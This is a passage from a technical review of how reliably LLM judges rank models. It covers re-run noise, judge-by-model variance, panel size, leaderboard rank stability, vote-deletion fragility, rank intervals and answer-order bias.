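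With Gemini as the judge, 6 of the 9 Arena-Hard pairs would be unresolved even if it gave the same verdicts on every run. Re-run noise alone leaves some pairs unresolved, but almost all of them are already unresolved because of the choice of prompts. Re-run noise added an unresolved pair in only one of the seven cases. Haiku has 3 unresolved pairs in the re-run column despite a flip rate of 0.13%, or less than one changed verdict per 500 prompts. This is possible because some neighbouring models had such similar scores that one changed verdict could swap their order.

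In the running example, judging new prompts would narrow the interval more than re-running the judge on the same ones. The variance of the paired difference was 0.239, which gives an interval of ±4.3 points. For plain wins and losses, the variance between runs is half the flip rate, so a judge with Gemini's flip rate of 4.9% would contribute about 0.025 for each model, or 0.049 in all. The interval already includes this noise because every verdict in the data does. Judging all 500 prompts a second time would narrow the interval to ±4.1 points. Using the same number of judge calls on 500 new prompts would narrow it to ±3.0, although the models would also have to answer them.

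Ayyagari nevertheless recommends at least five re-runs for any published leaderboard entry. In the example, five runs would give ±3.9 points. Re-runs are mainly useful for showing how noisy the judge is and which prompts are close calls, and re-running a sample of the prompts would be enough for that.

A cheaper remedy, available with some judges and already used by AlpacaEval 2, is to average the possible verdicts, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this average with the single most likely verdict and found the average more accurate in 92 of 120 tests. When GPT-4o graded answers without reasoning first, averaging raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a labelled winner, from 84% to 88%, mostly by breaking ties. The gain is usually smaller for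 judges that reason before they answer, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict by the time they give it, and the probabilities don't show what verdict a different line of reasoning would have led to.

### Why more prompts cannot remove disagreement between judges

None of Ayyagari's three bootstraps replaces the judge. Anand's design does, because all nine of his judges graded the same systems' answers to the same prompts, three times each. From about 350,000 of these judgments he estimated the error variance of one model's score relative to the others:

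V1/n + V2/k + V3/(nk) + V4/(nkr),

where n is the number of prompts, k the number of judges and r the number of times each judge grades each answer.

V1 is the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular prompts. V2 is the variance from judges favouring some models over others across the whole benchmark. V3 is the variance from judges favouring a model only on particular prompts, and V4 is re-run noise. The formula leaves out prompt difficulty and judge strictness because they affect every model equally and so cancel in any comparison.

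V2 is the only term not divided by n, so adding prompts doesn't reduce it. A judge that grades model A's answers 0.2 points too high on average will do so whether there are 80 prompts or 8,000. Another judge might not share that bias, so averaging over several judges reduces the error.

The error variances below come from Anand's figures for MT-Bench prompts graded from 0 to 5. The threshold is the smallest significant difference between two models' scores. It equals 1.96 times the square root of twice the total error variance, because both scores contain error.

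| Source | Variance | 80 prompts, 1 judge | 800 prompts, 1 judge | 80 prompts, 4 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, model by prompt | 0.286 | 0.0036 | 0.0004 | 0.0036 |
| V2, model by judge | 0.029 | 0.0293 | 0.0293 | 0.0073 |
| V3, model by prompt by judge | 0.267 | 0.0033 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |
| V4, re-run noise | about 0.12 | 0.0015 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Total | | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| Threshold | | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

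V2 is the smallest of the four variances, but with one judge and 80 prompts it makes up more than three-quarters of the error. Using ten times as many prompts lowers the threshold only from 0.54 to 0.48, while adding three judges lowers it to 0.30. Re-run noise is minor here, as it was in Ayyagari.

Anand also checked the claim that averaging k judges divides V2 by k. He randomly sorted the judges into groups of two or three, treated each group's average as a single judge, and estimated the interaction again. The new estimates were between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted values, with a median of 1.01.

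### The single-judge ceiling

Anand summarises a benchmark's precision by its reliability, the variance between the models' true scores divided by that variance plus the error variance. A reliability of 1 would mean that new prompts and new judges gave the same scores, and 0.8 is a customary minimum. With one judge and unlimited prompts, every error term except V2 disappears, so the reliability cannot exceed

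variance between models / (variance between models + V2).

This is the single-judge ceiling. For MT-Bench the variance between models is 0.044, so the ceiling is 0.044/(0.044 + 0.029), or 0.60.

| Prompts from | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 prompts, nine / six |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
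| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |
| Anand's own screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |

The nine judges include a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of a judge already on the panel, accessed through another provider. The six are current models from two companies. Anand treats the six as the relevant group, and their results are much less alarming. His remark that a single current judge can never reach 0.8 on MT-Bench is poorly supported, because the 95% interval around 0.798 runs from 0.68 to 0.87.

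Like separability, the ceiling depends on which models are compared. When Anand compared his 14 models instead of all 42 combinations of model and prompt set-up, the nine-judge ceiling for MT-Bench fell from 0.600 to 0.404. The threshold is a better guide for two given models because it does not depend on how far apart the other models are.

Human raters disagree about models too. Anand compared LLM judges with people on SummEval, a set of news summaries from 16 systems. The ratio of system-by-rater variance to between-system variance was 0.07 to 0.13 for LLM judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. Replacing one LLM judge with one human expert would therefore make the result depend more on who did the rating. The LLM judges may have agreed because they shared the same preferences, so their agreement doesn't show that they were more accurate.

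### Better instructions and better prompts

Anand obtained the ceilings above with a general grading instruction. MT-Bench's native instructions use a scale of 1 to 10 and give the judge reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding. In his matched test, the native instructions raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 (the match with the six-judge figure is a coincidence). With 30 prompts, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3, at no extra cost per judgment.

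Most of this gain came from wider gaps between models. The threshold fell by only 8%, but Anand's figures imply the typical gap between two models' scores grew by about 40%. A judge that can check a maths answer against a correct one has more basis for scoring a right answer above a wrong one. Anand changed the template, the scale and the reference answers together, so his test can't show which mattered most.

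The choice of prompts can have a similar effect. Anand built his screened set by having GPT-4.1, which was not on the panel, grade five systems' answers to 71 candidate prompts, then keeping the 38 on which the grades differed most. With 30 prompts and one judge, the threshold for this set was 1.24 points, about twice the 0.63 for MT-Bench, but the systems' average scores spanned 2.63 points, compared with 1.09 on MT-Bench. Relative to the systems' spread, the threshold was 1.77 standard deviations for the screened set, 2.67 for MT-Bench and 1.57 for Arena-Hard. The screened set distinguished the systems better than MT-Bench did but not better than Arena-Hard, because prompts that separate models also tend to rank them in different orders.

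### Why a ceiling of 0.986 still leaves a high threshold

The highest ceiling in Anand's study, 0.986, comes from the pairwise experiment he used to derive his win-rate thresholds. He concludes that one judge is enough for pairwise tests. Many published gains fall below his thresholds, which he attributes to these tests having only a few hundred prompts.

His own formula suggests that adding judges would help more than adding prompts. The model-by-judge variance in this experiment was 0.0011. With one judge and unlimited prompts, the threshold is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or about 9.2 points. That is less than a point below his threshold of 10.1 for 500 prompts, and still above the median published gain of 7.0. Disagreement between judges accounts for about 83% of the error variance at 500 prompts.

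The high ceiling and the high threshold are compatible because the systems' win rates varied so widely, from 10% to 87%, with a standard deviation of about 28 points. Judge preferences moved a system's score by about 3.3 points, which is small compared with that spread but about as large as the 3-point gap between the models in the running example. One judge is enough to rank GPT-3.5 Turbo and a much newer model correctly, but it may not be enough to rank two versions of the same model.

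The 0.0011 estimate is unstable, and so are the thresholds calculated from it. Anand's separate estimates for each answer order, with and without the oldest models, range from 0.00034 to 0.00207, which gives thresholds of about 5 to 13 points with unlimited prompts. Even at the lowest estimate, judge disagreement would account for more than half of the error variance at 500 prompts.

### When the judge is part of the score

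Whether prompts or judges matter more therefore depends on the claim. If the score is meant to reflect only Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments, V2 is not an error and the choice of prompts dominates, as Ayyagari found. If the result is meant to hold for any comparable judge, the confidence interval should include V2.

The running example gives very different intervals for the two claims. The lower row adds Anand's interaction variance of 0.0011 for each model.

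| Claim | 500 prompts, 1 judge | 1,000 prompts, 1 judge | 500 prompts, 4 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judges used prefer A | 3 ± 4.3 | 3 ± 3.0 | 3 ± 4.3 or less |
| Comparable judges prefer A | 3 ± 10.1 | 3 ± 9.7 | 3 ± 6.3 or less |

A developer who compares checkpoints with the same judge every week can reasonably use the upper row. A paper that claims a new training method is better needs the lower row, unless it limits the claim to the judge it used. The 3-point gap is the same in both rows and is not significant in either.

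The lower row has a weakness, because "comparable judges" is a vague population. Nobody draws judges at random from all suitable models, and Anand's six current judges come from only two companies. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats judges as fixed because he regards the judge as a researcher's choice with no meaningful population behind it. He recommends reporting how much the result changes when the judge changes. Ayyagari similarly advises using at least two judges from different families or limiting the claim to the named judge. Two judges are too few to estimate V2, but they can show whether both pick the same winner.

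Another option is to define the score by a named panel. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning in each task, estimates how lenient each of its five judges is and subtracts the difference. A researcher can then use any of the five and place a new model on the same scale. Changing the judge moved a model's estimated ability by up to 0.36 units on the benchmark's scale before the correction, and the bias was at most 0.06 after it. The correction works only within the panel, because a sixth judge's leniency would be unknown. It removes only overall leniency, so it would not help if a judge favoured a particular model.

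### Disagreement about single answers

Messing's main example shows that judges can disagree widely without creating a ceiling. Three judges classified 141 answers from four models as safe or unsafe, on prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. He varied the temperature and the wording of the judges' instructions, and repeated every combination eight times, for a total of 50,760 judgments. Disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for 44% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions accounted for about 4%.

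This 44% differs from Anand's V2. Judges may disagree about whether a particular refusal is adequate. Such disagreements partly cancel as more answers are added, and adding judges also reduces their effect. In Messing's calculations, doubling the number of answers cut the error variance by 39%, while using one judge instead of three raised it by 106%.

Messing's figures describe the precision of an average safety rate, not of a comparison between two models. Each of his items is one model's answer to one prompt, so a judge's general preference for a model would be mixed in with its verdicts on individual answers. Under his formula, adding more answers would then appear to average out that preference. Messing says that interactions between the tested model and the judge lie outside his method. The 44% also depends on which answers were judged. Since 94% of them were safe and most verdicts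 were unanimous, the disagreement came from a small number of borderline cases.

### Why a panel counts for less than its size

Adding judges helps most if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 examples each labeled by 100 people. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human label.

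The effective number of votes in a panel of k judges is

k/(1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured an r of 0.391, so his nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Five judges were already worth 2.0. As k grows the formula approaches 1/r, so no number of judges with this correlation would be worth more than about 2.6.

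The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. On two similar tasks the best judge beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But researchers need human labels to identify the best judge, and a panel protects them against picking a poor one. Kohli chose many examples on which people disagreed, and some of the "errors" the judges shared on these may be reasonable readings.

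Repeating one judge helps even less than adding similar ones. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) collected one, three and five votes per comparison from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, at a temperature high enough for its verdicts to vary. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. For the Qwen3 models they tested, the errors of repeated votes had correlations above 0.94, so almost every mistake recurred.

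The evidence is inconsistent on whether mixing model families makes judges' errors more independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 judge set-ups were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new instruction. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a similar pattern on one dataset, but on another, judges from the same family shared slightly fewer errors than judges from different families. Their ten judges, five small open models with two instructions each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

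Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula, the three were worth 1.41 independent votes. Wrong labels could explain part of the correlation. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge also made independent mistakes on 5% of the pairs, their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.33, because good judges would all contradict the same wrong labels.

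A larger effective number of votes does not guarantee better verdicts. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number to 3.83 by combining six frontier judges with five small open ones, which made different mistakes but also more of them. This panel was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while three frontier judges alone were right on 93.3%.

### What this means for comparing two models

The effective number of votes should not replace k in Anand's formula, because it measures whether judges are wrong on the same prompts, whereas V2 measures whether they differ in which models they favour. Judges may all fail on the same difficult prompts without favouring either model, and then the gap between the models hardly changes. Anand's check suggests that averaging reduces V2 in proportion to the number of judges.

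That check compares judges only with one another, so it can't detect a bias they all share. If all of them favour longer answers, their agreement makes V2 small, and the shared preference counts as a real difference between models. Adding more judges of the same kind won't remove this bias. On SummEval, when Anand went from 10 summaries and one judge to 50 summaries and nine judges, reliability rose from 0.711 to 0.959. Rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and it did not improve over the last few enlargements of the test.

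The members of a panel also affect the result. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used models from four open families as both contestants and judges. In 18.5% of the pairwise comparisons, other panels produced a different outcome from a panel that gave each family equal weight. A paper that uses a panel should therefore name its members, just as it would name a single judge.

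Researchers can also overstate what a panel has found by counting every vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues drew sets of 100 prompts. Each prompt had two answers, one labelled better than the other, and ten votes on which should win. The difference was significant in 79% of the sets when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when it first averaged the ten votes on each prompt. Depending on the subject, up to 28% of the sets showed a significant difference only under the first test.

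Anand's formula can also be used to divide a fixed budget between prompts and judges. For MT-Bench, with his general instruction and all nine judges as the reference group, the best use of 120 judge calls per model was 30 prompts with four judges. For 360 calls it was 60 prompts with six judges, and for 1,080 calls it was 108 prompts with ten. At every budget, the best plan ran each judge only once per prompt. These plans ignore the cost of writing prompts and generating answers, and they assume the result is meant to hold for other judges. For a claim about one specific judge, every call should go to a new prompt.

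## How far rankings move when the judge or a few votes change

A leaderboard combines many comparisons between pairs of models into one ranking. Researchers have tested how stable that ranking is by rerunning the judge, replacing it, or deleting some of the votes.

### Measuring how much a ranking changes

Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose one test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and a second ranks them B, A, C, D, E. Of the ten pairs, only A and B switch order, so tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and exactly reversed ones −1. The share of pairs in opposite order is (1 − tau)/2.

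Spearman's correlation, the other common measure, depends on how many places each model moves. For the same two rankings it is 0.9. Many papers call either figure a "rank correlation", so readers need to know which one a paper is reporting.

Top-k stability means that the same k models fill the first k places, in any order. In the example, the leader changes, but the top-2 and top-3 sets don't. If C and D had swapped places instead, tau would still be 0.8, but the leader would stay the same and the top-3 set would change.

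Two rankings can have a high tau even when chance decides the order of the closest models. Suppose A and B are equally good, C is clearly worse, and D and E are equally good but worse still. Eight of the ten pairs have a clear winner, and the order of the other two is random. Rankings from two tests of these models would have an average tau of 0.8. With ten models in five pairs, where the two models in each pair are equally good and the pairs clearly differ, the average would be 0.89, although the order within each pair would still be random.

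### Re-running the same judge

Ayyagari re-ran each judge ten times, which gives 45 pairs of runs. The table shows how much the ranking of ten models on Arena-Hard changed between the two runs in a pair. It includes ranges because two models sometimes tied exactly at the cut-off.

| Judge | Average tau between runs | Run pairs with a different top 3 | Run pairs with a different top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
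| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.98 | 0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 51–62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.92 | 0% | 53% |

Each judge kept the same model in first place across all ten runs, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. The changes in rank came from models with nearly equal scores. Haiku, the judge with the highest tau, almost never changed a verdict, but its top five was unstable because the fifth and sixth models had almost the same score. Top-k stability therefore depends heavily on whether the cut-off falls between two models with close scores.

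If ten runs produce only two different sets, at most 25 of the 45 run pairs, or 56%, can differ. Sonnet 4.6's 53% matches a six-to-four split between two sets, so fifth place under that judge was close to a coin toss.

All these runs used the same prompts and answers, so Gemini's unchanged top three would not necessarily survive a new set of prompts.

### Replacing the judge

Switching judges changed the Arena-Hard ranking more than re-running the benchmark did. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.64 means two judges put about 8 pairs in opposite order.

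| Judges compared | Arena-Hard tau | Pairs reversed | AlpacaEval 2 tau | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 8 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 13 | not completed | |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 10 | not completed | |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 5 | not completed | |

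By comparison, two runs of Sonnet 4.5 differ on about two pairs. Model family doesn't reliably predict which judges agree, since Haiku's Arena-Hard ranking is closer to Gemini's than to either Sonnet model's.

Ayyagari limited the models' answers to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), which cut off about 13% of answers on Arena-Hard but hardly any on AlpacaEval. Judges may differ in how severely they mark an unfinished answer, so some of the Arena-Hard reversals may result from the limit rather than the models' quality. The AlpacaEval figures largely avoid this problem but don't include Sonnet 4.6, the judge that differed most from Gemini.

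The range was wider when Han compared five newer judges with 4,000 human votes on nine systems. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each put 2 in the opposite order from the human votes, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each put 6, and GPT-6 Luna put 15. A random order would reverse 18 on average. The median tau was 0.67, below the 0.8 Han had predicted. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its result. A low tau here means only that a judge's preferences differ from those of voters.

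With so few systems, tau can't show why a judge differs from the voters. Every judge's tau was within the range that random disagreements would produce. But of the 23 pairs with a clear human winner, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably found that winner on 22 with only 25 verdicts, while Luna failed to do so on 16 with up to 100 verdicts. At these sample sizes, choosing a different judge helped more than collecting more verdicts.

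Comparing a judge's conclusions with those of a second judge can show that the first is unreliable. Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs, but only 7 of these matched the human votes. When Han counted only the Luna conclusions that Haiku also reached, 7 of 8 matched, but the other 15 pairs were left without a conclusion. Checking Haiku against Flash-Lite didn't help, because both were right on the same 22 pairs and wrong on the other.

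Some recent benchmark papers report much more stable rankings. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research agents, a Qwen judge passed 88% of 9,874 results and a DeepSeek judge passed 82%. Yet on a subset of 20 tasks, their rankings of seven models had a Spearman correlation of 0.96, which means that only one pair of adjacent models swapped places. In nearly all the disagreements, Qwen passed a result that DeepSeek failed. Such leniency barely changes the ranking if it benefits every model about equally.

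*Omni-Persona* (2026), a test of how well models personalise their answers, also found that a new judge changed the scores more than the ranking. But the judge only partly determines the main ranking, because a keyword rule scores the questions that have no answer. The ranking based only on answerable questions, which the judge scores, changed more.

Rankings also depend on which model is used as the baseline. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* compared the rankings from different baselines with the ranking from comparing every pair of models directly. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau was 0.14 lower for the worst baseline than for the best, which would mean about three more reversed pairs among ten models. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model in the set.

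### Fifteen expected orderings

Ayyagari also tested 15 pairs of models with an expected winner. He based the expectations on developers' product tiers, model generations, public leaderboards and, in two cases, his own judgment. A pair passed if the expected winner scored higher in all ten runs. Twelve pairs passed with Gemini as the judge, but only eight passed with every judge. The table lists the other seven pairs and shows in how many of the ten runs the expected winner scored higher.

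| Expected order | Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash over Flash-Lite | AlpacaEval 2 | 10 | 0 | 9 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 over Opus 4.1 | Arena-Hard | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro over Qwen3-235B | Arena-Hard | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 over Haiku 4.5 | Arena-Hard | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick over Llama 3.3 70B | AlpacaEval 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 | – |
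| Qwen3-235B over Qwen3-Next-80B | AlpacaEval 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 over Qwen3-235B | AlpacaEval 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Ayyagari classifies the first three failures as disagreements between judges. Two clearly are, but the comparison of Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.1 looks more like a near-tie, since three judges split almost evenly between the two models. Only Gemini placed Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, which could reflect self-preference or the unfinished answers.

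In the next two failures, every judge favoured the expected winner overall, but one judge's choice changed in some runs. With Gemini as the judge, the two Llama models had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, so a few changed verdicts could reverse their order.

In the last two, every judge consistently chose the other model. Both expectations were Ayyagari's own, so these failures may mean only that he guessed wrong.

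A softer criterion requires the expected winner to come first in most of each judge's runs. Ten orderings pass it, including two that failed the strict criterion because a judge's results varied between runs. The strict criterion gets harder to meet with more runs. A model that comes first in 99% of runs would win all 40 runs across four judges only about two-thirds of the time. Most of the eight orderings that pass the strict criterion compare models of clearly different strength, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash-Lite. Because Ayyagari picked the pairs, the proportion that passed doesn't estimate how many published rankings would.

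### Removing a few votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to delete to change the leader in rankings based on the Bradley-Terry model.

Trying every possible deletion is impractical, so the method estimates how much the gap between two models would change if each vote counted slightly less. It deletes the votes that do most to keep the higher-ranked model ahead, recalculates all the scores and checks whether the order has changed. To test whether the top k models would change, it compares models inside that set with models outside it, starting with the pairs whose scores are closest. The recalculation confirms every change reported, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would have the same effect.

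On Chatbot Arena, deleting 2 of 57,477 human votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. In both votes, it had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Such upsets have a large influence because the Bradley-Terry model gives them a very low probability. In MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026), co-author Tamara Broderick suggests that some influential votes may come from mis-clicks or inattention.

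| Votes | Deletions that change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench, LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, human | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The human ranking was easier to change on Chatbot Arena, and the LLM judge's ranking was easier to change on MT-Bench, so neither kind was consistently more fragile. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, but its six models also differ widely in quality, which may contribute. Rankings can be fragile even without careless voters. Deleting 17 of 109,892 game results (0.016%) changed the leader in a ranking of basketball teams.

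#### Why this is not a confidence interval

A confidence interval accounts for chance in how the data were sampled, whereas the deletion test is a search for the deletions from the existing data that would change the result most.

In the running example, A alone wins on 67 prompts and B alone wins on 52. Deleting 16 of A's 67 prompts, or 3.2% of the benchmark, would put B ahead. If A's lead had just reached statistical significance, overturning it would take about 22 deletions, or a little over 4%. On 50,000 prompts with the same proportion of decisive results, a lead that just reached significance would be about 214 prompts, so deleting 0.4% would overturn it. The percentage needed to overturn a lead can therefore be small because the benchmark is large, and a small percentage does not by itself show that the result is unreliable.

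In the Chatbot Arena case, the two leading models were almost tied. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the human votes at random, the leader kept first place in 77% of trials. Deleting that many votes typically moves a gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so the lead was probably smaller than that, far below the 1.96 standard errors needed for significance. A confidence interval for the difference would also have shown that the order was undecided. In the judge-based ranking of Chatbot Arena, the leader kept first place in every trial.

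The deletion test is still useful because it doesn't assume that votes are independent. That assumption is doubtful when the same people vote repeatedly, and confidence intervals that rely on it may be too narrow. The test also identifies which votes researchers should inspect.

### Publishing uncertainty about rank

Leaderboards can publish a range of possible ranks for each model. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) build these ranges by testing every pair of models. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. For example, if there are five models, A to E, and C is significantly worse than A, significantly better than E, and not significantly different from B or D, then C's rank interval runs from 2 to 4.

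These tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. Correcting only for the comparisons that involve C gives C's interval 95% coverage. For a reader who picks a model after seeing the table, it is safer to correct for all pairs, which gives a 95% chance that all the intervals in the table are right at once.

Bootstrapping the ranks is simpler, but it is unreliable when models are equally good. Two models tied for first share the rank set {1, 2}, so a valid interval for either must contain both ranks. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, the bootstrap intervals contained the full rank set 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with them. The method based on pairwise tests reached 98% even with ties.

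*Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses rank intervals to label each model as certainly in the top k, certainly outside it, or unresolved. With its interval of 2 to 4, C would be labeled certainly in the top four but unresolved for the top three.

Since November 2025, LMArena, now called Arena, has published a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. Arena calculates it from the confidence intervals of the models' scores and treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. This rule can falsely tie two models whose score intervals don't overlap. Suppose model A's score interval is 1500 to 1520, B's is 1480 to 1510 and C's is 1470 to 1490. A's interval lies entirely above C's, but A's rank spread is 1 to 2 and C's is 2 to 3, so the rule calls them tied because both include rank 2.

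Grouping models into tied tiers causes a similar problem. If a test can't separate model A from B, or B from C, a rule that joins inseparable neighbours would put all three in one tier, even when A is clearly better than C. Ayyagari recommends calling two neighbours tied when a paired test can't separate them. That works for each pair, but it doesn't justify joining a whole chain of neighbours.

Rank intervals also depend on which sources of variation the calculation includes. Neuhof and Benjamini's *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) computes them for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. When the researchers treated every answer as independent, each model had a single possible rank, but several intervals overlapped when they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger set. Like Wang, they suggest ignoring differences too small to matter, for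 example those under 2 percentage points.

### When judges can recover the true order

Rank intervals based only on random error assume that a perfectly measured judge score would rank the models correctly. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is true without correct labels.

With two grades, such as pass and fail, unlimited data are enough to find the true order of the models if the judge has the same error rates for every model and passes good answers more often than bad ones. As shown earlier, the judged gap is then J times the true gap. J is positive, so both gaps have the same sign, but its value is unknown, so the size of the true gap remains unknown. If each judge may treat its own answers differently, two judges and at least four models are enough to find the order.

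With three or more grades, these conditions no longer guarantee the right order. Suppose a judge grades answers from 1 to 3 and gives two models these grades:

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 |
| Model B | 40% | 16% | 44% | 2.04 |

If the judge is perfect, B is better. But suppose it gives a 1 to one in five answers that deserve a 2, and makes no other mistakes. A's true grades would then be 5%, 75% and 20%, with a mean of 2.15, and B's would be 36%, 20% and 44%, with a mean of 2.08. A would be better, even though the judge's error rate is the same for both models. The observed grades fit both explanations, so collecting more grades from the same judge can't show which is right.

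This result applies to MT-Bench's ten-point scale and to win, tie and loss verdicts against a fixed baseline. A large enough gap can still show which model is better under any plausible pattern of errors, so the problem mainly affects closely matched models. Pass-or-fail grading avoids the problem only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model, and in Fiedler's tests they clearly were not.

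Vossler and colleagues therefore calculate Bayesian rank intervals that allow for a range of possible judge errors. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, their 95% intervals contained a model's true rank 85% of the time, compared with 72% for bootstrap intervals. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems graded on three levels, the figures were 56% and 54%. The Bayesian intervals' coverage on Omni-MATH rose to 90% only when they let the judges' behaviour vary much more from model to model.

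## Whether answer order, answer length and self-preference distort close comparisons

A judge that makes mistakes can still rank two models correctly if it makes the same mistakes on both, which depends on the type of bias. A preference for one position affects both models equally if their answers always appear in the same position. A preference for long answers helps whichever model writes more. Self-preference matters mainly when one of the two models comes from the same family as the judge.

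### How much answer order matters

To measure position bias, researchers show a judge the same two answers in both orders. Norman and colleagues did this with MT-Bench answers and recorded how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. They also counted how often swapping the answers changed the verdict, on MT-Bench and on the harder JudgeBench.

| Judge | First answer's share of wins, distance from 50% | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
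|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0 points | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7 points | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The distance from 50% is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 changed 18.1% of its verdicts but had little overall preference for either position. Some of those changes were probably re-run noise unrelated to answer order.

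The two measures are inconsistent for some judges. If a judge sees each pair in both orders and the first answer's share of verdicts is 19.2 points from 50%, at least 38% of its verdicts must have changed, but Qwen 3 8B changed only 18.9%. The same inconsistency affects 9 of the 17 judges with both figures. Ties may be the cause, because if a tie counts as a verdict against the first answer, a judge that often declares ties will seem biased even if it ignores the order. The rates of changed verdicts are therefore the safer guide. They also put Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the steadiest judges and Qwen 3 8B among the least steady.

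Order matters most when a judge can barely tell two answers apart, so averages over easy pairs understate its effect on comparisons of closely matched models. For example, when the answers were swapped, GPT-4o-mini changed three times as many verdicts on JudgeBench, where answers are harder to tell apart, as on MT-Bench. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimated 15 judges' preference for the first position by having them compare short factual answers in both orders. The estimates imply that Claude Opus 4.8 would pick the first of two answers it otherwise rates equally about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.1 and 30% for GPT-4o-mini.

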